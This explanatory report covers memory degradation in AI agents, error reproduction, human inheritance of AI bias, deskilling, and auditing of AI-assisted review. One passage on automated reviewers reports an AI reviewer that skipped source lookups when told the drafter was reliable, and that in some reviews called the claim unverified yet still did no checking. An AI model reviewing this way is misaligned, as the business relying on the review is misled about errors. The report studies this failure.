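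Repeated rewriting can also damage stored rules. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it update its written lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19. The source material was correct both times, so the damage came from the repeated updates.

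More capable models had the same problem. In another test, the team let four models from 2026 manage their own memories over 400 steps. All four improved at first and then declined.

| Model | Without memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

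At the end, Claude Sonnet 5 still performed better with its memory than without it, so the decline does not always cancel the benefit. But a short trial could end before the decline appears and show only the improvement.

In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. An AI judge traced 52% of the failures to a memory item that the agent had followed. In 20% of the failures the item was wrong, and in 12% it was valid but did not apply to the task. The judge found no link to memory in the other 48%, some of which may be ordinary variation between attempts.

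The study also included a simulated retail customer service task, on which the agent scored 86.8% without memory and 82.5% to 86.4% with four ways of storing lessons. A fifth version, which let the agent open the original case behind each lesson, scored 88.2%. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so stored lessons had no clear benefit on this task.

### How a deleted rule can return

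A manager can delete a wrong rule, but the mistake may come back. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a mechanism they call error reproduction. A faulty rule influences how an agent handles later cases, and the agent then derives the same rule again from the records of those cases.

In this invented example, the retailer's policy allows refunds on opened headphones within 30 days.

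1. A customer returns opened headphones, but the serial number does not match the order. The reviewer correctly refuses the refund.
2. The assistant saves a rule from this single case: "Refuse refunds for opened headphones." The rule omits the serial number, which was the actual reason.
3. Over the next month, 12 customers with valid claims return opened headphones. The assistant follows the rule and recommends refusing all of them. Reviewers reverse four of the recommendations and uphold eight, close to the catch rate for broken rules in the emissions experiment.
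4. A manager notices the rule and deletes it. The case records stay in memory.
5. The assistant later looks for patterns in its records. Nine of the 13 cases involving opened headphones ended in refusal, so it writes a new rule: "Opened headphones are usually not refundable."

The new rule is harder to recognise as a mistake than the old one. A manager who checked the old rule would have found one case behind it, with an obvious special reason. The new rule appears to have nine cases behind it, but eight of them exist only because of the old rule. The loop has entrenched the error by making it harder to remove. The retailer would now also have to correct the eight wrong refusals, because the assistant could imitate those records directly even if it never wrote another rule.

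*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traced errors through long conversations, and its results support repairing them in more than one place. Restoring the memory worked better than restoring only the affected questions, and restoring both nearly stopped the error from spreading.

An error is harder to remove once it has been copied into other memories. Common memory software shows a model its older memories when it writes new ones, so a detail can pass from one to the next. In a test reported in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), such software wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns, and deleting an original message did not delete the memories derived from it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-term memory in AI agents, notes that summaries can destroy the information needed to trace memories to their sources.

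Wang and colleagues break the risk into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the records used to write a new rule include a case handled with a faulty rule in view. Let α be the chance that a rule written from such records is itself faulty, and η the chance that the business then stores it. The chance of all three is:

q × α × η

If q is 40%, α is 25% and η is 50%, then 5% of attempts to write a rule will store a faulty one in this way. Deleting the original rule does not by itself lower q, because the old cases remain. A business can lower q by excluding those cases, or lower η by checking new rules before storing them.

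### The evidence for error reproduction

The evidence that errors reproduce this way is so far only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as suspect if agents did at least 5 percentage points worse on tasks where they had retrieved it than on tasks where they had not. In most of the six settings, rules derived from cases exposed to a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect themselves, by as much as 55 points.

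Difficult tasks could produce the same pattern. If the software retrieves a sound rule mainly for hard tasks, the rule will look suspect, and so will later rules about the same tasks. The paper does not report how many rules were in each group, so even the 55-point gap could come from only a few rules.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives stronger evidence that an old rule can affect a new one directly. They gave GPT-5.4 the same solved puzzles in the same order but restricted what it could see or change when it updated its memory.

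| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Could rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| Could only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Could add and delete lessons but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Could only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the original cases and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Hiding the old lessons raised accuracy from 50% to 70%, so seeing them had made the new lessons worse. But the cases in this test did not depend on the lessons. The test therefore does not show that cases influenced by a faulty rule can preserve it after it is deleted, which is the central claim about error reproduction.

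A smaller test by Wang and colleagues measured only the immediate harm of wrong rules. An agent solved 23% of 30 tasks without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with wrong ones. It solved about one task fewer with wrong rules than with none. In this test, most of the harm from a wrong rule was the loss of the help a correct one would have given.

### Writing rules afresh for each case

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, which stores case records but no inferred rules. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar cases and either reads them as they are or has a model write temporary guidance from them. The guidance can describe actions that worked, set out an overall plan or warn against past mistakes. Software chooses among these options based on how well each worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for the extra model call. The agent discards the guidance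 after the task but keeps the case record.

The team tested the design with three models on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks and then attempted a separate set of test tasks. The table gives average success rates across the three models.

| What the agent stored | Chores | Shopping | Science | Overall |
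|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 74.0% | 48.0% | 38.5% | 53.5% |
| Rules | 73.4% | 40.3% | 33.2% | 49.0% |
| Cases and rules | 70.2% | 44.5% | 33.3% | 49.3% |
| Cases, with rules made afresh | 82.7% | 51.2% | 45.8% | 59.9% |

Adding stored rules to stored cases lowered the overall success rate. Making new rules instead of reusing stored ones did best overall and needed the fewest model calls on average, partly because the agent sometimes used the cases directly.

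The new design came first in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. Both exceptions involved the model Gemma. On household chores, Reflexion, in which an agent stores written reflections on its earlier attempts, scored 98.0% against the new design's 97.3%. On the science tasks, storing both cases and rules scored 56.3% against the new design's 54.1%. Both gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance.

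The benefit also varied greatly between models. In a direct comparison on household chores, Llama 4 Scout succeeded on 54.7% of tasks when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it stored the guidance for reuse. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, which was much better at these tasks, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Discarding also helped both models on shopping tasks, by 12.3 points for Llama 4 Scout and 6.7 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

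Anti-Persistence would not fully protect the retailer in the headphones example. The eight wrong refusals would still be in memory, and the assistant could infer the same bad rule from them each time it handled a new claim. Because the rule would not be stored, the manager could not find and delete it.

Discarding rules also means losing good ones. The team had GPT-5.5 approve rules before an agent stored them. On the shopping tasks, this raised the success of an agent that relied on stored rules from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%, so rules that pass a check can still reduce success. These results concern rules that a model inferred from its own work, so they give a business no reason to stop storing its official refund policy.

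### Knowledge bases in business use

Businesses already use knowledge bases that grow in this way. *SiriusHelper* (2026), for example, describes a technical support assistant that turns daily tickets into written procedures and adds them to its knowledge base.

The largest documented case is Vigil, an assistant for customers of ByteDance's cloud service. *Help Without Being Asked* (Liu, He and Zhang, 2026) describes how Vigil joins chats between customers and support staff and answers questions the staff have not yet reached. Between March 2025 and January 2026, it processed 131,433 support conversations and collected 272,325 knowledge entries on its own. It learns from the staff's answers, the documents they share, and its own answers when someone clicks "Accept".

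After Vigil answers, a model reads the rest of the conversation and decides whether to keep, update or delete the memory entries used for the answer. It can correct or remove those entries if staff later give a different answer, but it counts the answer as correct if nobody returns to the topic.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on 300 support conversations, with an AI judge deciding which answers were correct.

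| Version | Accuracy with ByteDance's model | Accuracy with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| No learning from conversations | 15.4% | 38.9% |
| Learning, without review of past answers | 40.9% | 53.7% |
| Learning, with review of past answers | 59.1% | 62.4% |

Even without answer review, Vigil's loop did much better than no loop, unlike the store-everything policy in the experiment by Xiong and colleagues. The most likely reason is that Vigil gained new information from people, while the agents in that experiment stored only their own results. The baselines also differed, since Vigil without learning had no company knowledge to consult, while the agents with fixed memories had correct examples.

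Even with the answer review, about 41% of Vigil's answers were wrong, and a wrong answer that nobody disputes leaves its source in place. Liu and colleagues expect later conversations to expose bad entries, but this requires someone to notice the mistake and say so. The "Accept" button has a similar weakness because customers can click it too. The paper does not report how many of the stored entries are wrong.

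*Iterate Until Retrieved* (Hazoom, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives people more control over what enters the knowledge base. The company Mosaic AI turns users' corrections into short entries for businesses that use its assistants. One entry might be the rule that only a workspace owner can reset another person's password in a particular version of a product. By default, an entry stays unpublished until an administrator or the owner of that knowledge approves it, but customers can switch on automatic publication.

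If corrections are published automatically, little in the described process would stop a false one. A model first checks whether the user's comment contains enough information to write a reusable fact, but not whether the fact is true. The software then rewrites the entry until the assistant can find it reliably. On real past questions about the same topics, this rewriting raised the share of searches that found the entry from 52.3% to 77.3%, and it would make a wrong entry easier to find too.

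The published tests would not reveal such an entry either. They measured whether answers reflected the user's correction, because no independent right answers were available. An assistant that repeated a mistaken correction would have scored well. In a live test, Hazoom and colleagues hid the entries from a random 20% of users for five days, and thumbs-up ratings fell by 11.44% relative to the comparison group (p = 0.055, just short of the usual threshold for significance). Users seem to have liked the entries, but this does not show how many were true. The study also does not address entries that become outdated.

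Some systems protect selected rules from later changes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a customer-service agent whose instructions forbid it to contradict or weaken any memory labelled "VERIFIED RULE". If a new case conflicts with such a rule, the agent normally has to save a separate note about the conflict. Protecting rules this way guards against the gradual damage that Zhang and colleagues found, but it also preserves any rule that was wrong from the start or became wrong when the policy changed. The notes could reveal these errors if someone reads them.

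## When reviewers pick up the assistant's errors

Notes about conflicting rules help only if the reader knows which rule is right. Someone who has worked with the assistant for months may have learned the wrong rule from it.

Suppose the retailer's assistant keeps recommending that reviewers refuse gift returns, although the policy allows them. A reviewer who approves one refusal to clear the queue has accepted a wrong output, but might well have allowed the return without the recommendation. If the reviewer now believes that gifts are not refundable, however, they will refuse the next gift return even with the assistant turned off. The psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute describe people who carry over errors in this way as inheriting the AI's bias.

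In a correction loop, a reviewer who has picked up the assistant's bias confirms its errors and may "correct" it when it handles a gift return correctly. Hiding the assistant's output prevents reviewers from just accepting it, but does not change what they already believe.

### Errors that remain without the AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to check tissue images for an invented disease. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. A simulated AI classified most images correctly but always misclassified those with a 40 to 60 split. People working without the AI rarely made mistakes on these images.

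Two of the experiments tested what happened after the AI's help ended. In one, 199 people judged 60 images, with half of the people getting the AI's advice, and then everyone judged 25 more without it. In the other, 197 people judged 40 images with advice and 40 without, some starting with the advice and others without it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), a follow-up with 243 people, added a warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged the type of image that the AI always got wrong.

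| Experiment | With the AI | After using the AI | Without having used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 199 people | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, 197 people | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| 2026, warning | 32% | 15% | 6% |

Noticing the AI's mistakes did not reliably keep people from adopting them. In the experiment with 197 people, about 81% said they had noticed some. Practicing without the AI first did not prevent this either. The error rate of people who started alone rose from 7% to 37% once they received the AI's advice.

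In the same experiment, the bias also spread to new cases. Some of the later images had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. People who had already used the AI classified 74% of these images in the direction of its error, compared with 53% for people who had not yet used it. A business usually relies on staff judgement most when the rules don't settle a case, and an inherited bias could be especially hard to spot in those cases.

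The evidence that the warning helps is mixed. In the experiment shown in the table, the difference between 15% and 24% was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment in the 2026 paper found a clearer benefit. After the AI was removed, error rates were about 14% for people who had received the warning and 28% for the others.

These experiments show that the errors can outlast the AI's advice, but not for how long. The 2026 experiments took about 15 minutes in total. Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have needed time to start paying full attention again, in which case the errors should fade. Or they may have learned a new rule from the AI, which could last until someone corrected it.

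Evidence from workplaces is scarce. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed unintentionally after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively guessed the model's criteria.

### From people to an AI and back

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied how a bias can pass from people to an AI and then to other people. Their experiments, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, involved 1,401 participants.

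In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

Another 50 people then worked with this classifier. On each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change theirs. Before working with the AI, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, their first answers averaged 56.3% "more sad" and reached 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the AI's answer for that group of faces, so they were not just copying it. But the AI remained part of the task throughout, so this experiment does not show what would have happened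 after it was removed.

When the second answer came from a person, participants' judgements did not shift significantly. Both the AI's answers and the "AI" label contributed to the effect. "More sad" answers reached 55.3% in the last block when the researchers presented the AI's answers as a person's, and 54.6% when they presented other people's answers as an AI's.

The classifier was more biased than the people it learned from because their answers were inconsistent. The researchers showed this by training it on different sets of labels. In the next table, bias is the number of percentage points by which "more sad" answers exceeded 50%.

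| Labels used for training | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| True answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight bias | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The classifier trained on random labels always gave the more common answer, like the model in the earlier example that labels every picture as a nurse. Something similar could happen at a business whose reviewers disagree widely about a type of claim but refuse slightly too often overall. An assistant trained on their decisions might refuse nearly all such claims, and the reviewers might then learn from its refusals.

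Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but they tested only one pass from people to an AI and back to people. They did not retrain the classifier on the second group's answers, so further growth is an extrapolation.

Another of their experiments did test people after exposure to an AI's output. One hundred participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. Some then saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. This group's choices of white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%, while a comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change. The researchers did not test how long the effect lasted.

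### Loss of skill

Reviewers can also get worse at finding errors without adopting any particular mistake from the assistant. Researchers call this deskilling, and the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

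The study compared 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

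This study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. He also questions whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits.

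Two other results in the paper are reasons for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced. A change in patients or workload could have lowered detection both with and without AI, but so could a loss of skill that AI only partly made up for. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so the study provides no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

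In a letter published under the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may redirect their attention when a tool takes over part of a task, for instance by watching each frame less closely but taking more care to view the whole bowel. The letter recommends regular practice without AI and measuring performance separately with and without it. In reply, the study team says it meant the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

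A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
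|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the AI, but their apparent gain after its removal almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor had performed each examination. Some of them performed very few examinations in the last phase.

After the AI was removed, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding estimate for adenomas in Poland was 0.69, so a loss of that size seems unlikely among the experienced Norwegian doctors. A smaller loss would be compatible with both studies. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors still had it on other days and may have come to rely on it.

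*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results "a reassuring signal". The combined evidence does not establish that routinely using AI makes experienced doctors worse at working without it.

There is even less evidence about office staff. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment at Alibaba in which customer-service staff could use, change or ignore an AI's suggestions. Customer ratings rose most for staff who started with the lowest ratings, but fell for those who started with the highest. The highest-rated staff may have picked up worse habits, or the suggestions may only have slowed them down or replaced better replies. The experiment did not examine long-term learning or deskilling.

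### Learning good practice from an assistant

Working with an accurate AI can also improve people's own judgement. In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Their average error was 15.0 percentage points when they worked alone and 13.5 when they worked with an accurate AI, even though they gave each estimate before seeing the AI's answer. An AI that always guessed too high made their own estimates higher. The accurate and biased AIs influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Asking reviewers whether the assistant has affected their judgement may therefore reveal little about the errors they have learned.

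The best evidence of learning in office work comes from *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who studied customer-support staff at a company that introduced an AI to suggest replies during chats. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, summarises an early version of the study, which covered 5,179 people. The AI raised productivity and improved customer sentiment. It especially helped newer and less skilled staff, but did not significantly help the most skilled.

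When software outages cut off the AI's suggestions, staff who had been using them still handled chats faster than before the AI was introduced. The gains were larger for people who had followed the suggestions more closely, which fits the idea that they had learned from them.

But faster chats do not show that the answers were correct. Staff will work faster during an outage if they have learned a good way to diagnose a problem, but also if they have learned to refuse every gift return without checking the policy. In the experiment at Alibaba, staff responded faster with the AI, but customers came back with unresolved problems about as often as before.

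### Staff judgement as the standard of correctness

Inherited bias can still distort an audit in which staff judge cases without seeing the assistant's answers. Suppose the retailer audits 100 gift returns, all of which the assistant has wrongly refused. In the tissue experiment, people who had not yet used the AI made mistakes 7% of the time, and people who had used it made mistakes 33% of the time. Auditors with the first error rate would find 93 of the wrong refusals, while auditors with the second would find only 67. The assistant would look more accurate in the second audit, even though it made the same errors in both. These rates come from a simple laboratory task, so they illustrate the problem but do not predict its size.

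Adding auditors helps less than it might seem to, because people who have learned the same wrong rule make the same mistakes. Let h be the share of staff who always apply the wrong rule, and assume that the others never do. The chance that a majority of three randomly chosen auditors gets a gift return wrong is:

3h²(1 − h) + h³

If a third of the staff have learned the wrong rule, the panel is wrong 26% of the time, only slightly less often than one auditor. If half have learned it, a panel is no better than a single auditor. If two-thirds have, the panel is wrong 74% of the time, and the auditors' agreement would make the error look like settled policy.

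This problem also affects the limit on distortion that Taori and Hashimoto derived, which depends on people labelling some new cases without the model's help. Staff who have inherited the model's bias can formally meet that condition and still repeat the model's mistakes in their labels.

When a written rule applies, the retailer can check staff decisions against the policy and the original documents. It can also use auditors who have never worked with the assistant, although new employees may not know the work well enough. If experienced staff judged a set of cases before the assistant was introduced, the retailer can ask them to decide those cases again without it. Different decisions would show that their judgement has changed, but they may have learned something useful, or the policy may have changed too. For a goodwill refund or the tone of a letter, there may be no rule that settles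 whether the new judgement is better.

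## Checking corrections before they change the system

Corrections from staff who may have learned the assistant's mistakes need checking too. A wrong correction to one gift return costs one customer a refund, but if the retailer stores it as a rule, every later customer with a gift return may lose a refund as well. Feedback review checks corrections before the retailer stores them as rules.

### Six steps from correction to update

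Suppose the assistant recommends accepting a gift return. A reviewer refuses it and types, "Gift returns need the buyer's original receipt." The retailer's policy asks only for a gift receipt. A full feedback review would go like this:

1. The refusal takes effect for this claim, but the general lesson waits in a queue. The assistant handles other gift returns as before.
2. Someone responsible for the returns policy compares the lesson with the current text. The text contradicts it, so the lesson goes no further and the retailer reopens the claim.
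3. If the lesson had been sound, the team would have tried the update on two sets of past claims. A fixed set shows whether the update breaks something that used to work, and a set from recent weeks shows whether it suits current products and rules.
4. The updated assistant would then handle a small share of claims alongside the old version before taking over the rest.
5. Throughout, the software records where the lesson came from: the claim, the reviewer, the version of the policy, and the rules the assistant had in view at the time.
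6. If the update later proves wrong, the retailer removes it along with everything the assistant derived from it.

The sixth step depends on the fifth. In the headphones example, the manager deleted a faulty rule but left eight wrong refusals in memory, and the assistant derived the rule again. If each record had listed the rules in view, the retailer could have found every claim the rule affected with one search, reopened those claims, and kept the old records out of later training and rule-writing. Without those lists, someone would have to reread a month of refusals.

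Keeping bad cases out is usually easier than finding them later. Strict selection improved the memories of the agents described earlier, while methods for finding contaminated labels sometimes did no better than chance.

### A customer-service system built around review queues

In July 2026, Wu and colleagues described a system that answers questions for customers of a financial platform and follows most of these steps. Records of its live conversations go only to review queues.

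Many of the corrections come from support staff who take over conversations the assistant could not finish. Their screen shows the customer's question, the assistant's attempted reply, any business rules that matched and up to 50 help articles. They mark the article that answers the question. If the software ranked that article too low, the choice becomes a training example for the ranking model, together with seven high-ranked articles that do not answer it. If the ranking was fine but the assistant chose badly, the right and wrong choices become an example for the model that makes the final decision. If no article fits, the case goes to the people who maintain the knowledge base.

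Before updating anything, the team checked which part of the system was weakest. On 309 past questions, the right article was among the 50 retrieved in 97% of cases but came first in only 56%. Switching to GPT-4o for the final choice changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The team therefore retrained the ranking model instead of replacing the language model.

The team started with 506 groups of training examples and dropped 14, or 2.8%, a much smaller share than Airbnb's filter removed. In some of these groups, the question and the "right" article clearly did not match. Others paired several unrelated requests with one answer, or relied on a human correction that the team considered weak. The team also kept these groups out of the test data because their labels were unreliable. That decision makes sense, but it means the test omits some of the muddled requests that real customers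 send.

The main test used 200 past conversations that the team had kept out of all training. A conversation counted as correct only if every reply in it passed review.

| Version | Correct conversations, of 200 |
|---|---|
| Original ranking and decision models | 173 |
| Retrained ranking model only | 177 |
| Retrained decision model only | 181 |
| Both retrained | 185 |

Wu and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. If the first and last rows came from separate samples, the margin of error on their difference would be about six percentage points, the same size as the gain. Comparing the versions conversation by conversation would give a more precise estimate. A sealed test also becomes less reliable with reuse, because a team that keeps picking the version that scores best gradually fits its system to those 200 conversations.

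The team checked for side effects on six public ranking tasks unrelated to its customers. Ordinary retraining lowered the average score from 66.1 to 65.6. The team preferred a version that also learned from a second model's relevance scores, which raised the average to 66.6. For changes to the instructions, the team replayed 200 development conversations and examined which cases each new wording fixed and which it broke. The first change raised the share of correct conversations from 79% to 83%, and the next two together added half a point.

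The decision model learned from only 117 pairs of better and worse choices. In 53 pairs, the better choice was to ask the customer a question instead of giving a wrong answer. In 38, it was to choose a different article, and in 26, it was to answer instead of asking a needless question. This balance may explain why preference training worked here after failing at T-Tech, where the model learned to favour whichever kind of action was most common among the corrections.

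After launch, reviewers scored 1,508 conversations handled by the new system and 1,508 handled by an older one. They judged 89.5% of the new system's conversations correct, compared with 79.0% of the older system's. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but customers reached the two systems by different routes and may have had different problems.

The process has three weaknesses. Reviewers judged replies against the company's help articles, so a reply that repeats a wrong article would pass. Support staff see the assistant's attempt before they mark the right article, which could sway their choice. Corrections collected at handover miss wrong answers that customers believed.

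### What an audit sample can establish

Finding those answers takes an audit sample. Suppose the retailer draws 300 accepted outputs and the judges find no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero. If it is e, the chance of drawing 300 clean cases is (1 − e)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when e is about 1%. The retailer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. After n clean cases, the limit is:

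1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

A limit of 1% still allows 100 wrong outputs in every 10,000. If the judges find one error in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and if they find two, it rises to about 2.1%.

The limit is much looser for small groups. If only 30 of the 300 cases are gift returns, and none of them has an error, the error rate on gift returns could still be as high as 9.5%. A retailer worried about gift returns should draw a separate sample of them.

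The sample size also has to be set in advance. At a true error rate of 1%, about one in twenty samples of 300 will contain no errors by chance. A manager who keeps drawing new samples until one has no errors has about a 40% chance of getting one within ten attempts.

Lijo applies this arithmetic to the decision to stop checking altogether. In the example where checking is no longer worthwhile below an error rate of about 0.85%, a business would need 352 clean audits of reasonably independent cases on the same kind of task to justify stopping. Lijo's AI drafter produced 140 briefs without a natural error. That would put its error rate below 2.1% if the briefs were independent, but they drew on only 20 sets of company filings.

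An audit of accepted outputs measures how many errors got through, but not what share reviewers caught. Planting known errors and counting how many reviewers catch measures that share more directly. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. If they catch 120 of 200, the interval narrows to 53% to 67%. Fifty planted errors are enough to distinguish good review from very poor review, but a decline from 60% to 50% could easily go unnoticed.

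The result also depends on which errors the business plants. People in the emissions experiment caught misspelled numbers far more often than broken rules, so a test of only misspelled numbers would overstate how well reviewers catch errors if their work is mostly applying rules.

The retailer can also estimate the catch rate without planting anything. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 outputs and correct 200, all of which were truly wrong. An audit of 300 of the 9,800 accepted outputs then finds three errors, or 1%. That suggests reviewers missed about 98 errors and caught 67%. But three errors in a sample of 300 are compatible with anything from about 20 to 280 missed errors, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 41% to 91%.

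None of this is free. At five minutes a case, 300 judgements take 25 hours of expert time.

### Why judges should not see the answer first

Judges who see the assistant's answer before deciding may accept it for the same reasons the reviewers did. If they do, the assistant's score will be too high, as GPT-4's was in the labelling experiment.

Suppose 12 of the retailer's 300 sampled outputs are wrong. Judges who see only the claim and the policy might find 11 of them and report an error rate of 3.7%. Judges who read the assistant's decision first, and notice only a third of its errors, would find four and report 1.3%. The retailer could mistake the lower rate for a good reason to cut back on review.

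For a yes-or-no decision, blinding is simple. The judge receives the claim, the original documents and the policy, and records a decision. Software then compares the judge's decision with the assistant's, and a second person settles any disagreement without knowing which answer came from which source. Letters are harder to judge blind because many different letters can be right. Before reading the draft, the judge can list the facts a correct letter must contain, such as the appeal deadline. Lijo recommends blind audits of finished work done both with and without AI, so that the comparison includes the errors people make on their own.

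Judging corrections well sometimes requires information that the reviewers never had. In SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, states draw a random sample of households every month, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the participants again and collect new information, according to *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. An auditor who only reread the file would miss a job that the household had never reported.

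Judges can also lose their independence by relying on AI. The opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that several contractors hired to grade AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. If a business pays judges by the case and never checks their work, their judgments may come from the same kind of system that produced the original outputs.

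### Automated reviewers

An AI reviewer could read every correction in the queue, which no expert has time to do. Its performance depends heavily on whether it consults the source.

Lijo tested this on the financial briefs described earlier. Each brief had nine figures, one of them wrong. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could see the correct figures only by looking up one line of one filing at a time. Lijo fixed the number of lookups at different levels and gave the reviewer 25 briefs at each level.

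| Lookups allowed | Wrong figures caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Without a lookup, the reviewer caught none of the wrong figures. These included numbers from an earlier period and numbers with two digits swapped, which look plausible on the page. With one lookup, it did about twice as well as it would have by choosing a line at random, and nine lookups were enough to check every line.

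In another part of the experiment, the reviewer chose how much to check. It corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed the error. The 16 errors it missed were all in briefs where it had not looked up such a line, so it needed to do more checking rather than use better judgement.

When Lijo understated the drafter's error rate, the reviewer usually checked nothing. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the stated rate as unverified but still did no lookups. An AI that reviews corrections might also skip lookups when told that the corrections come from experienced staff. A business should therefore have its software require the lookups instead of leaving the choice to the reviewer.

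These results come from one model and a task with exact answers. Many corrections can't be settled by checking a line in a filing, so a reviewer has to look for gaps and contradictions. Litvak (2026) tested something closer to that in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and some by deleting it, and gave the papers to eleven AI systems between March and June 2026. The best, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Newer models may well do better.

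Using several different systems helped much more than using one system several times. When Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times each, the repeats found no additional errors. The most useful addition to the best single model was Refine.ink, a specialised commercial tool that caught only 57 errors but found some that the others missed. It cost about $8.77 per error caught, compared with about four cents for GPT-5.5.

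The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and none of the systems flagged the omission. Omissions matter in a correction loop because rules often go wrong by leaving out a condition. The faulty rule about headphones, for example, left out the mismatched serial number that had justified the original refusal.

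Pooling systems works well only to the extent that they miss different errors. All eleven systems missed the same 7 in 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, at the rates Litvak measured, they would all have missed only about 1 in 6,500. Some errors are harder to catch, and several of the systems were versions of the same model.

A correction loop can make such shared blind spots worse. If one model drafts the answer, checks the correction and scores the updated assistant, the same misunderstanding can affect all three steps. Using models from different companies for the three jobs should help, but GPT-4 and Llama chose labels more like each other's than like those of people working alone. The audit sample therefore still needs human judges who look specifically for what is missing.

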